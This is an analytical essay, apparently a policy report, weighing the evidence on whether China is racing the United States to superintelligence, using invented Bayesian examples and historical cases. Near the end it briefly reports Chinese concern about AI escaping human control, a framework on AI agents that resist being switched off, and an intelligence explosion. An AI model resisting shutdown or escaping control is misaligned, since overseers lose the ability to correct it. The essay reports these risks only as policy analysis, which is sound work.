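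Other officials saw the same acts and did not change their minds. Vance did not regard even the invasion of Afghanistan as proof of expansionist aims. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, still believed that the Soviet Union was expansionist even after Mikhail Gorbachev made major concessions. Leaders also gave great weight to personal impressions. Reagan came to trust Gorbachev partly through private meetings, but Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, relied on Hitler's private assurances.

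Intelligence services preferred to count weapons, but this also misled them. In April 1938, Britain's military chiefs estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. They reasoned that Germany would not fight until it was ready, but it went to war in September 1939.

Yarhi-Milo's cases support Glaser to the extent that acts requiring sacrifice can change minds, but they also show that a convinced hawk or dove can explain such acts away. She does not assess which officials judged correctly. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that diplomatic messages can also convey intentions, even when sending them requires no sacrifice.

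### How much does heavy investment prove?

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. In this example, which uses invented figures, China might be one of three kinds of state. An expansionist China wants to dominate others, a fearful China wants to avoid being dominated, and an indifferent China does not much care who leads in AI. An analyst starts with the probabilities in the second column below, then learns that China is investing heavily in AI.

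| Kind of state | Probability before | Chance that it would invest heavily | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansionist | 30% | 0.9 | 0.27 | 36% |
| Fearful | 50% | 0.8 | 0.40 | 53% |
| Indifferent | 20% | 0.4 | 0.08 | 11% |

The products add up to 0.75, which is the overall chance of seeing heavy investment. Dividing each product by that total gives the last column. The probability of an expansionist China is

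0.27 / 0.75 = 36%.

The investment is good evidence that China is not indifferent, but it does little to distinguish ambition from fear, because a fearful state would invest almost as readily as an expansionist one. If only an expansionist China would be a committed racer, p has risen from 30 to 36 per cent, well short of the 55 per cent at which racing broke even in the earlier example. To reach that threshold, the analyst would need another observation that is about 2.2 times as likely if China is expansionist as if it is not.

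An analyst can easily come close to 55 per cent by mistake. China's chip purchases, data centres, research budgets, official plans and training programmes may all result from one decision to invest. If so, an analyst who treats them as five independent pieces of evidence, each with the probabilities in the table, will raise the estimated chance of an expansionist China to 52 per cent when it should be 36 per cent.

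The result also depends on the analyst's initial beliefs. A hawk who began with 60 per cent for expansionist, 30 for fearful and 10 for indifferent would end at 66 per cent for expansionist. A dove who began with 10, 60 and 30 would end at 13 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, and they still disagree as much as before. Weinberger and Vance may have been stubborn, but if the evidence was this weak, two unbiased officials could also have disagreed for years.

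An action would be more useful evidence if the three kinds of state would take it at very different rates. Suppose the United States offered to let inspectors count the chips in its data centres and monitor their use if China did the same. An expansionist China would lose the chance to race in secret by accepting, so suppose the probability that it would accept is only 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a fearful China and 0.6 for an indifferent one. The probability that China was expansionist would then fall from 36 to 10 per cent if it accepted and rise to 51 per cent if it refused.

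A refusal to allow inspections is harder to interpret if a fearful state would probably refuse too. Chinese officials might worry that inspectors would steal their technology or pick out targets for an attack. If a fearful China had only a 20 per cent chance of accepting, a refusal would raise the chance that China is expansionist to just 41 per cent. American negotiators could therefore learn more by designing inspections that a fearful government could tolerate.

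### What makes a signal costly

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes four ways for a government or company to make its promises about AI credible. It can tie its hands, for example by publicly committing to test its models. It can spend money upfront that it can't recover, for example on large test facilities. It can commit to later costs, such as continuing checks on how its data centres use their chips. Or it can pay now for something that may recoup its cost over time, such as research into making models easier to interpret.

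These measures signal peaceful intentions well only if a hostile state would give up more by adopting them than a peaceful one would. Spending money on them is not enough. A state that wanted to dominate the world with AI would also want to test its models and understand how they worked, so it might gladly fund both. Outside checks on chip use reveal more, because they would make a secret race difficult.

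CSET also warns that private companies can send signals that conflict with their government's. American companies carry out most American AI research, so a White House promise to slow down might not persuade China unless the companies visibly slowed down too. If they did, their lost revenue would be evidence that the promise was sincere. A slowdown would reassure China less if it happened because the companies had run out of chips.

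Even an honest signal is good evidence only for a limited time. A Chinese government that opened its data centres to inspectors in 2027 would give good evidence of its intentions then, but a new leader could expel the inspectors in 2032. Repeated checks partly solve this problem, since an expulsion would be a warning. They help less with d, because nothing China does without a decisive strategic advantage can fully reveal what it would do with one.

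### Three fears and what became of them

The US effort to beat Germany to the atomic bomb is the best-known case of a race against a rival that had largely dropped out. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and many of the physicists who urged the United States to build a bomb were refugees who knew how good their German colleagues were and feared that Hitler would get one first. But Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the materials and workers.

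The Americans did not know this, and their own project was only getting under way in 1942. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the project only because of Germany, learned late that year that the Germans had given up. He left Los Alamos in December, but hardly anyone followed him. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August.

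The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists still thinks the scientists were right to press ahead with the bomb in 1942, given what they knew. That seems fair, since Germany was at war with the United States and had conquered most of Europe. The scientists understood Hitler's general intentions but were mistaken about his progress towards a bomb. Americans who fear China today are in nearly the opposite position, because they can see a large AI programme but have much weaker evidence of what it is for.

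Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project is more awkward for defenders of racing. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1942 but had lost its basis by the end of 1944, and the project continued anyway. By then it had its own momentum and other purposes. The American effort also helped the Soviet Union build a bomb sooner, because Soviet spies stole the designs.

The missile gap of the 1950s was a mistake about both weapons and motives. The US Air Force expected hundreds of Soviet missiles when there were only four. The army and the navy had given lower estimates, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes, but other officials sidelined them, and the government kept the true figure secret for years. The alarming forecasts assumed that the Soviet Union wanted to build as many missiles as it could, but it could probably have built more than it did.

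Yarhi-Milo found similar circular reasoning in American intelligence estimates of the 1970s and 1980s. Analysts forecast Soviet weapons by assuming something about Soviet intentions, then used the forecast as evidence of those intentions. An analyst of Chinese AI could do the same by assuming that China is racing for superintelligence, forecasting a huge secret programme, and then citing the forecast as proof that China is racing.

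Western governments made the opposite error with the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of such weapons. Soon afterwards it secretly expanded its programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments were strongly suspicious after the leak, but they learned the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

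People who feared in 1972 that the Soviet Union would cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention were right. The convention had no inspections, so a state that planned to cheat could sign it with little risk, and its signature was weak evidence of good faith. But cheating did not necessarily mean planning to attack. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet bioweapons agency Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same thing and changed his mind only when he visited American sites in December 1991. The United States had in fact renounced biological weapons in 1969.

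Two of these three fears turned out to be exaggerated, but we can't infer from them how often such fears are exaggerated, because historians and campaigners choose cases that make a good story or support a point. A fair estimate would need a list of every occasion on which a government suspected a rival of a secret weapons programme, including the forgotten ones. Even with that list, it would be hard to judge which fears were justified, because if a threat deters an aggressor, the fear of that aggressor may look groundless afterwards.

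Glaser's judgments about arms races need the same caution. He concludes that three large ones made the states that chose them less secure: Germany's naval buildup against Britain before 1914, Japan's against the United States in the 1930s, and the American decision in the 1970s to put several warheads on each missile. But he also holds that an arms race can be a state's best option when not racing would be more dangerous.

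### Why hawks sound convincing

Psychology gives some reason to think that governments tend to be too suspicious of their rivals. In *Hawkish Biases*, Kahneman and Renshon (2009) imagine a leader who hears conflicting advice from a hawk and a dove. They list seven common biases and argue that nearly all of them would make the hawk more persuasive than the evidence warrants.

One bias inflates p directly. People tend to explain what others do by their character and overlook the pressure they are under. In a well-known experiment, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro and took them as a sign of the writers' own opinions, even when they knew the writers had been assigned a side. When a disliked rival behaves well, however, people say that circumstances left it no choice. A hawk can then claim to be right whether China races or slows down.

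People also overestimate how well others can read their intentions. In 1949, Dean Acheson thought that only a guilty state could fear NATO. He later wrote that the Chinese could not possibly have doubted the peaceful intentions of the forces approaching their border in the Korean War, but China sent in almost 800,000 troops. An American government that overrates its transparency will underestimate r, the chance that its conduct frightens China into racing, and will do too little to reassure China.

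Overconfidence distorts estimates of the chance of winning, which affected the break-even probability in the earlier worked example more than almost anything else. Kahneman and Renshon cite a survey in which people who had started small businesses typically put their chances of success at 80 per cent or more, although only about a third of small businesses succeed. If an American official made the same mistake about a race in which the true chance of winning was one in three, the official would think racing justified whenever p was above 27 per cent, when the correct threshold was 71 per cent.

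Proposals from an enemy also seem worse than they are. In one experiment, Israeli Jews thought less of a real Israeli peace plan when they were told it came from the Palestinians. A Chinese offer to slow down AI would probably get the same reaction in Washington, just as Amodei's proposal did in the Global Times.

These findings are a reason to give hawkish arguments less weight, though nobody can say how much less. Most of the experiments had nothing to do with war, and Kahneman and Renshon admit they cannot prove that a bias caused any particular decision. They found "no deep reason" why the biases should all favor hawkish views. They also name the obvious exception, the politicians of the 1930s who made excuses for Hitler.

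### Treating a possibility as a certainty

Another bias on Kahneman and Renshon's list, pseudo-certainty, is especially relevant to threats with several steps. In an experiment by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants considered a two-stage game with a 75 per cent chance of losing in the first stage. Before the game began, they had to choose what they would receive if they reached the second stage: a sure $30 or an 80 per cent chance of $45. About three-quarters chose the sure $30. But players had only a 25 per cent chance of reaching the second stage, so the real choice was between a 25 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $45. When Kahneman and Tversky described the choice that way, most people preferred the chance of $45.

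People ignored the first stage because an outcome in the second looked certain. Kahneman and Renshon see the same error in Israeli arguments of the 1970s against returning the Sinai Peninsula to Egypt. The Sinai would certainly have been useful to Israel if another war had broken out. Opponents of returning it paid less attention to the chance that doing so would prevent the war. Israel gave it back, and decades of peace followed.

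Bessent's remark that there is "no day after tomorrow if China wins" has the same structure. The United States has to choose whether to hold back before it knows the result, and its choice affects whether there is a race for China to win. A listener who thinks only about the world in which China has won will overlook this and see no point in having held back.

The best-known rule of this kind comes from Dick Cheney, then the American vice-president. According to a 2006 account by the journalist Ron Suskind, Cheney said in November 2001 that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the government should respond as though it were certain. This became known as the one-percent doctrine.

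Acting on a 1 per cent chance of a threat can be sensible when the response does little harm. Questioning a few scientists does far less harm than losing a city, so a 1 per cent chance may be enough to justify it. A race for superintelligence is expensive and creates its own danger. Under the break-even formula, a p of 1 per cent justifies racing only if wrongly holding back is at least 99 times as bad as racing needlessly, but in the earlier worked example, racing needlessly was the worse mistake.

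The doctrine can also require contradictory actions. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that China will use superintelligence to enslave other peoples, and a 1 per cent chance that an American race will end in the loss of human control. A government that must treat both as certain would have to race and avoid racing at the same time. In practice, people who reason this way apply the rule to the danger they already fear most, so their apparent caution only reflects the opinion they started with.

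### Doubt on both sides

China may still be a threat. Anyone who says that China is merely frightened is also claiming to know its intentions, and has no better access to them than Bessent does. In the Bayesian example, the evidence still left a 36 per cent chance that China was expansionist, which is far too high to ignore. Dismissing it would repeat the mistake the British made about Hitler. How much evidence a government needs before it exposes other people to danger is also a moral question, which cannot be settled by probabilities alone.

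Chinese officials have the same difficulty with the United States. Mearsheimer observes that they cannot know who will run American foreign policy in the future, but they know that every president since the Cold War has wanted the United States to remain the most powerful country. When he wrote in 2010, the United States had been at war for 14 of the previous 21 years and accounted for 43 per cent of the world's military spending. It had sent aircraft carriers to waters near Taiwan in 1996. Americans mostly saw their own forces as defensive, as the Chinese did theirs.

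Since then, the White House has published a plan to win "global dominance" in AI. American officials may mean that they want to sell more software and set technical standards. A Chinese official cannot verify that, and one who followed Cheney's rule would have to assume the worst and race.

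## Is China racing to superintelligence?

China invests heavily in AI, but it is racing to superintelligence only if someone there is also trying to get there first at the expense of safety. It matters whether that is a company or the government, because a company can race without its government having decided to, and the Chinese government could probably stop the company.

### Government plans

The State Council's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan set a goal for 2030 that writers in English describe differently. Transformer says China aims to become "a world leader" in AI, while RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, says "the global leader", which implies surpassing every other country. Under either reading, the goal is leadership in AI generally, and the plan came out five years before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of a race to superintelligence.

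The Chinese government's targets for 2030 are for AI to be a $100 billion industry and to add more than $1 trillion of value to other industries, such as health care, manufacturing and farming. Chinese planners therefore expect about ten times as much from using AI as from selling it. RAND found that officials in Beijing talked mainly about such uses, while people in Washington sometimes talked about a "race to AGI".

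In August 2025 the State Council launched AI Plus, an initiative to spread AI through the economy. According to Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026), its targets are for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 per cent penetration across all sectors by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Meeting these targets doesn't require superintelligence. They also hint that in 2025 the leadership didn't expect machines to surpass humans at everything before 2030, since officials who expected that would have had little reason to plan the spread of AI applications that far ahead.

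The 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy until 2030, followed in March 2026. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* notes that it is the first such plan since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips. The word "intelligent" appears 16 times in the draft plan, according to *"China Speed" Lights Up the Global AI Development Map*, Chinascope's summary of an article by the state news agency Xinhua. This shows that AI matters to the planners, but they apply the word to industry, culture and public services. The government's 2026 work report also set a new goal of a "smart economy" (World Internet Conference, 2026).

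Plans like these are fairly good evidence of what the government wants, because local officials and companies use them to decide where to put money. If the government misstated its priorities, it would mislead those officials and companies. But it would not describe a secret programme in these plans.

The Wire China argues that it is a mistake to infer from Beijing's focus on adoption that China is not "AGI-pilled", slang for convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. It cites two strong Chinese models from 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2, which surprised people who had made that inference. American policy supports this objection, since President Trump's AI Action Plan also dealt largely with markets and standards while American companies were trying to build superintelligence.

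Some Chinese officials talk about AI as a contest between great powers. In an essay from around 2024, Yin Hejun, the minister of science and technology, called AI the "largest variable" in national competitiveness. Yu (2026), the head of a state research academy, reports in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* that Xi Jinping has twice chaired Politburo study sessions on AI and regards its faster development as a strategic question. Officials could say the same about competition in chips or robots. Bequelin (2026) writes in *Shooting the Suns* that China has long treated science as a main engine of development and state-building, so grand language about a technology is not unusual there.

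### What the companies want

Chinese companies are more open about wanting AGI. The chief executive of Zhipu, a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University, told Thorbecke that AGI has been its mission since 2019. The founders of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have the same ambition. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, gave a talk on his company's path to AGI and then to superintelligence. He treated AGI as a starting point and expected later systems to improve themselves repeatedly.

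By 2026 several companies were talking about recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considers self-improvement "a very plain idea". The South China Morning Post reports that American companies have made it a priority as they try to widen their lead over Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes it as the American companies' dominant theory of how to build AGI.

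But Chinese companies seem to expect less from superintelligence, or to expect it later. In September 2025, the head of Zhipu predicted that AI would surpass humans only in some respects by 2030, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China’s Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030* (2025). A week earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI had said superintelligence could arrive by then. The analyst Kyle Chan writes in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies are working on self-improving AI but think takeoff is still far away, partly because they have too little computing power. He thinks Chinese policymakers share this view. A commentary in the business magazine Caixin, *China’s Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026), goes further and argues that progress in large language models is stalling.

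Chinese companies strike jacquesthibs as "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled". A company that doesn't believe in superintelligence will not race to build it, but will also take few precautions against it. If its self-improving system turned out more powerful than expected, the company could reach superintelligence by accident.

Company leaders also have reasons to exaggerate their ambitions, because they compete for investors and engineers. Some of their staff are less optimistic about AI. In November 2025, Chen Deli of DeepSeek told a conference that AI might eliminate most jobs within 10 to 20 years, and urged companies to warn the public which jobs would go first.

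In September 2026 another DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, explained on his blog why he kept working on technology he expected to overtake him at his speciality within a year. If he stopped, he wrote, other companies would build it anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He was especially afraid of Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI, which he compared to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* condemns the comparison but reports that Chinese readers overwhelmingly supported the post.

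Liu's argument is nearly the same as the American one, with the countries reversed. He reasons like a conditional racer, though about companies rather than states, and his remedy is to give everyone cheap access to the strongest AI. His blog shows that fear of an American victory motivates at least some of the people who build Chinese AI, though one engineer's blog is not evidence of government policy.

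### Chips, money and the lag

The Chinese government has an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups and is building a national network to pool computing power. Local governments have set up their own laboratories, and companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance have added tens of billions of dollars. RAND judged in June 2025 that this spending still fell short of private American investment, such as the $100 billion to $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. It also found that the state was wasting chips by allocating them inefficiently. A government running a single urgent project would probably have allocated them more carefully.

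American export controls force Chinese companies to choose between building better models now and developing a supply of chips that sanctions cannot cut off. This makes their behaviour harder to interpret. If China wanted to race but could not get the chips, it would train smaller, efficient models and concentrate on selling applications, but it might also do this if it had no wish to race.

If Chinese companies had more chips, it would be easier to tell whether they were racing or focusing on adoption. Using the chips mainly for enormous training runs would suggest racing, while using them to serve more customers would suggest adoption. In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would license sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". A Brookings commentary argued that Trump might be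 right if superintelligence was not close. The decision is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing would matter if China won, because a government that fully believed this would be unlikely to sell China the chips.

Estimates of how far China lags behind in AI vary. DeepSeek took four months to release a competitor to OpenAI's first reasoning model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model much better at carrying out cyberattacks than earlier models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that a co-founder of Zhipu promised an equally capable Chinese model by the end of the year, and that the American think tank IAPS expected one in February 2027. These forecasts imply a lag of eight to ten months.

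The co-founder had a product to promote. His colleague Tang Jie was less upbeat in January 2026, saying that the gap between Chinese and American models "may not have narrowed" (Geopolitechs, *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*). Tang's remark is more believable because Zhipu had just listed its shares in Hong Kong, which gave him a financial reason to say the opposite. Chinese state media are more confident. *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) puts China in the "first tier" of AI. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) cites Kimi K3, which was the largest openly available model, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training).

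A small lag shows that China could join a race to superintelligence, but not that it wants to. The lag may also depend on how fast American companies move. If Chinese companies progress partly by copying American methods, an American slowdown would slow them too for a while, whether or not they wanted to slow down. Chan sees no sign that they would choose to, since they are trying to move faster to close the gap.

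### How seriously do officials take the danger?

On 16 November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an article about an "intelligence explosion". It warned that AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

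Other readers were more cautious. The article may express the journal's view rather than a change of policy, and it doesn't call for slower development. Some Chinese readers also take its term *zhineng baofa* to mean something looser, like a burst of intelligence.

The article had precedents. In February 2026 People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, interviewed Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who argued for putting safety before superintelligence. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried the interview under the headline "Better slow than sorry". In July Qiushi printed Wen's *让技术永远成为人的工具* (2026), a commentary whose title means "Let technology forever remain a human tool". Samm Sacks writes in *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* that a September report linked to China's internet regulator discussed a catastrophic loss of control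 over superintelligence, and that the main standards body had published a framework covering AI agents that resist being switched off. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) also reports that policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that worry researchers at Anthropic.

Other officials and advisers give these dangers much less weight. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said development comes first and fear should not hold it back. According to SIA's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, a Russian summary of a Hong Kong report, he would restrict only systems that could exceed their design or change their own goals. China Daily called Amodei's proposal to slow down a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer argues in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's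 rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

The danger Chinese officials mention most is political. Sacks quotes the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, who warned in September that hostile forces could use AI for "cognitive warfare" against China's political system. In *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, Puel (2026) argues that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. This concern with control gives the Party reason to fear AI that nobody can control, but also reason to fear falling behind a foreign power in AI.

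The Qiushi article is therefore evidence both for and against the view that China is racing to superintelligence. Until recently, China's leaders did not seem to believe in superintelligence, which was a good reason to think China was not racing to it. If they now do, they may see it as a prize as well as a danger. A government that fears losing control is less likely to be a committed racer, but more likely to be a conditional racer than a government that has never thought about superintelligence.

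The Chinese government's actions are better evidence than articles. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that in 2023 Chinese companies held back new models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI. The government accepted this delay in the year after ChatGPT came out because it feared the political content chatbots might produce. It can evidently slow its own companies for a danger it takes seriously, but it has not yet done so over the risk of losing control of AI.

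Little money goes to independent safety research in China. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* attributes this to rules that make it hard for philanthropists to fund independent organisations, and describes people who would gladly do the work if anyone paid them. The lack of funding therefore may not mean that China is sacrificing safety for speed.

### The case that China is not racing

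In November 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in "China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race" that the congressional commission that wanted a Manhattan Project for AGI had not shown that China was racing to build it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued more broadly in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025) that the story of two countries racing to superintelligence misrepresents China's priorities and may cause the race it describes.

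In 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published a debate on this question between a Believer and a Skeptic, and judged the Skeptic the winner. The Skeptic found no clear sign that senior Chinese policymakers expected AGI soon. These policymakers treated AI as one important technology among many, and when they discussed it they usually meant things like industrial automation. The Skeptic also argued that China had no crash programme or central effort to pool the country's resources, and that its leading laboratories had far less money than their American rivals.

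Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon. In his account, Beijing's answer to American fears is that the Americans are welcome to slow down if their own AI frightens them, but China will not. That answer would fit a country that is not trying to reach superintelligence first, but a country committed to racing would also want Americans to hear it.

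The Skeptic's case is strongest on whether China has a state programme, which would leave traces in budgets and chip allocation. It is weaker as a description of the whole country, because private companies build the leading American models too, and nobody concludes from this that America is not racing. The debate also took place more than a year ago, before the talk of self-improvement and the Qiushi article.

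### The case that it is, or soon will be

The Believer relied mostly on China's response to DeepSeek. The company's R1 model impressed the world in January 2025, and high-level meetings, policy signals and new promises of investment followed. Xi had also spoken of mobilising the country as it once did for "two bombs, one satellite", the Maoist programme that produced China's nuclear weapons and its first satellite. The Skeptic replied that Xi had not called for this kind of mobilisation for AGI. Most of the excitement was about applications, with companies adding DeepSeek to products ranging from WeChat to air conditioners.

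China could still mobilise. It already has companies that want AGI, a state with the power to direct them, and a leadership that has begun to discuss an intelligence explosion, so if it decided to race, it could move much faster than a country that had to build an industry first. This is a good reason to keep watching China, but it does not show that China has decided to race. A forecast that it will is open to the same doubts as any other forecast of a government's intentions.

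Defenders of racing can also reply that China would have good reason to hide a superintelligence project, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme, so public plans about smart factories would prove little.

How much the lack of evidence for a secret Chinese project should reassure us depends on how easily China could hide one. Suppose an official starts with a 20 per cent belief that such a project exists, and thinks that if it did, there would be a 60 per cent chance that outsiders had found no trace of it. Finding no trace should then lower the official's belief to 13 per cent. If the chance of finding no trace were 95 per cent, the belief should fall only to 19 per cent. So if China could easily hide a project, the lack of evidence should reassure us only a little, but it should never make us more suspicious.

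A superintelligence project would probably be harder to hide than a biological weapons program. A bioweapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine factory, but a large AI project would need a lot of electricity and a big share of China's scarce chips, and the companies that lost those chips would notice.

That Chinese companies publish their models is also evidence against a secret race. About 70 per cent of the modified models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, derive from Chinese originals, according to Trivium China. A state that wanted a decisive lead would not let its best companies give their work to everyone, including the Americans. But publishing helps companies that are behind win users, and they could stop once they were ahead. Schaefer thinks a serious security incident might also lead the government to restrict publishing. Judging by the government's conduct over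 COVID-19, she expects it would cut off outsiders and not share what had happened. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether China was racing or being careful.

### Who promoted the idea of a race?

*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, studied where the idea of a race with China came from. It found that technology companies had used the story of such a race to argue for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. One of the four also wrote the history in Transformer, which draws on the paper.

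Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement just after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang had also told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His claim is hard to reconcile with RAND's comparison, though he and RAND may have counted different kinds of spending. Scale had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive warned that either America or its adversaries would own AI, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Soon after publishing his essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in chips, energy and data centres.

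Samm Sacks described how this works in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". According to the history in Transformer, though, some of the people who tell the story sincerely believe it.

When someone benefits from others believing a claim, their word is weaker evidence for it, because they might well have said the same thing if it were false. Suppose an executive who profits from fear of China has a 90 per cent chance of warning of a race if there is one and an 80 per cent chance if there isn't. A listener who thought a race was 40 per cent likely should raise that estimate to only 43 per cent after hearing the warning. If the warning came instead from an expert with nothing to gain, who had an 80 per cent chance of giving it if there were a race and a 20 per cent chance if there weren't, the same listener should raise the estimate to 73 per cent.

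The warning should not make the listener think a race less likely in either case. A locksmith who warns about burglars wants to sell locks, but burglars still exist. Critics are wrong to treat the profits of Scale and Palantir as proof that China is not racing, just as others are wrong to take Wang's word that it is. It is better to set the testimony aside and look at evidence that anyone can check, such as budgets, chips and published models.

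Claims that there is no race deserve the same skepticism. Chinese state media have an interest in denying that there is one, since the idea of a race helps to justify export controls. For example, a China Daily commentary reproduced in CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026) urges the two countries to turn competition into cooperation. Almost everyone who knows much about this subject works for someone with a stake in it. Transformer itself discloses that its main funder also paid for some of the research centres that influenced President Biden's policy on chips.

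### Four different races

People who say that China is racing may mean any of four things:

| China is racing for | Who, on the evidence | Would American restraint change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | The government, openly | Hardly, since the aim is economic growth |
| Self-sufficiency in chips | The government and many companies | Perhaps, if restraint included looser export controls |
| AGI | Several companies, openly | Partly, if they depend on following American methods |
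| Superintelligence | Alibaba by its own account, and perhaps others | Unknown |

The claim that "China won't pause" is very probably true of its adoption of AI and its push for self-sufficiency, but neither is racing in the sense that matters for the American argument. The claim is plausible for Chinese companies pursuing AGI, because they have commercial reasons to continue whatever America does. They might still stop if their government told them to.

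The claim that China is racing has the least support for superintelligence, where the argument for racing depends on it most. Alibaba has published an ambition to build superintelligence, Zhipu and Tencent are interested in AI self-improvement, and nobody outside China has shown that the state has a programme. Rendall and colleagues therefore seem right that China is not yet bent on this race, but the evidence does not show that China would hold back if the United States did.

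In Lohn's terms, the Belief that China is a committed racer to superintelligence is low, but its Plausibility is much higher, because the answer depends largely on decisions that Chinese leaders may not have made. Without making assumptions about those decisions, an official could not use this evidence to reach the 55 per cent needed in the earlier example, but could not honestly put the figure close to zero either. A few developments would be much stronger evidence than another speech. p should rise sharply if the government took chips from many companies and gave them to one laboratory, or if leading researchers moved to a project they could not discuss. It should fall if regulators delayed a model because they feared losing control of it, as they once delayed chatbots over politics.

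## How bad would a Chinese victory be?

Even if China is racing, that justifies an American race only if a Chinese victory would do great harm. Politicians usually treat this as obvious. Amodei has given more reasons for it than most, in a series of essays that began with "Machines of Loving Grace" in October 2024. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted AI to advance more slowly but agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He thought Chinese projects would take alignment risks that American companies were preventing. Even if nothing went wrong, he wrote, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-controlled drones. In November he repeated, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

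Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls Amodei's claim about the danger "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei goes straight from a Chinese lead to military domination without explaining the steps in between. This is fair criticism of the September essay, but his earlier essay, from January 2026, supplies several of the missing steps.

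### From a lead to domination

A Chinese lead in AI would end in domination only if the lead became a decisive strategic advantage, China's leaders kept control of their AI, they then chose to subjugate other peoples, and that subjugation lasted. The example below uses invented figures and starts with China already having the most advanced AI. Each probability assumes that everything in the rows above it has happened.

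| Step | Chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage | 40% | 40% |
| China's leaders keep control of their AI | 70% | 28% |
| They choose to subjugate other peoples | 50% | 14% |
| The subjection lasts | 60% | 8.4% |

The last figure is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.084. An official who gave these answers would think three of the four steps at least as likely as not, but should put the chance of lasting domination at only about 8 per cent. The same answers imply a 12 per cent chance that China builds a decisively powerful AI and loses control of it, so a Chinese lead is more likely to lead to that than to lasting domination.

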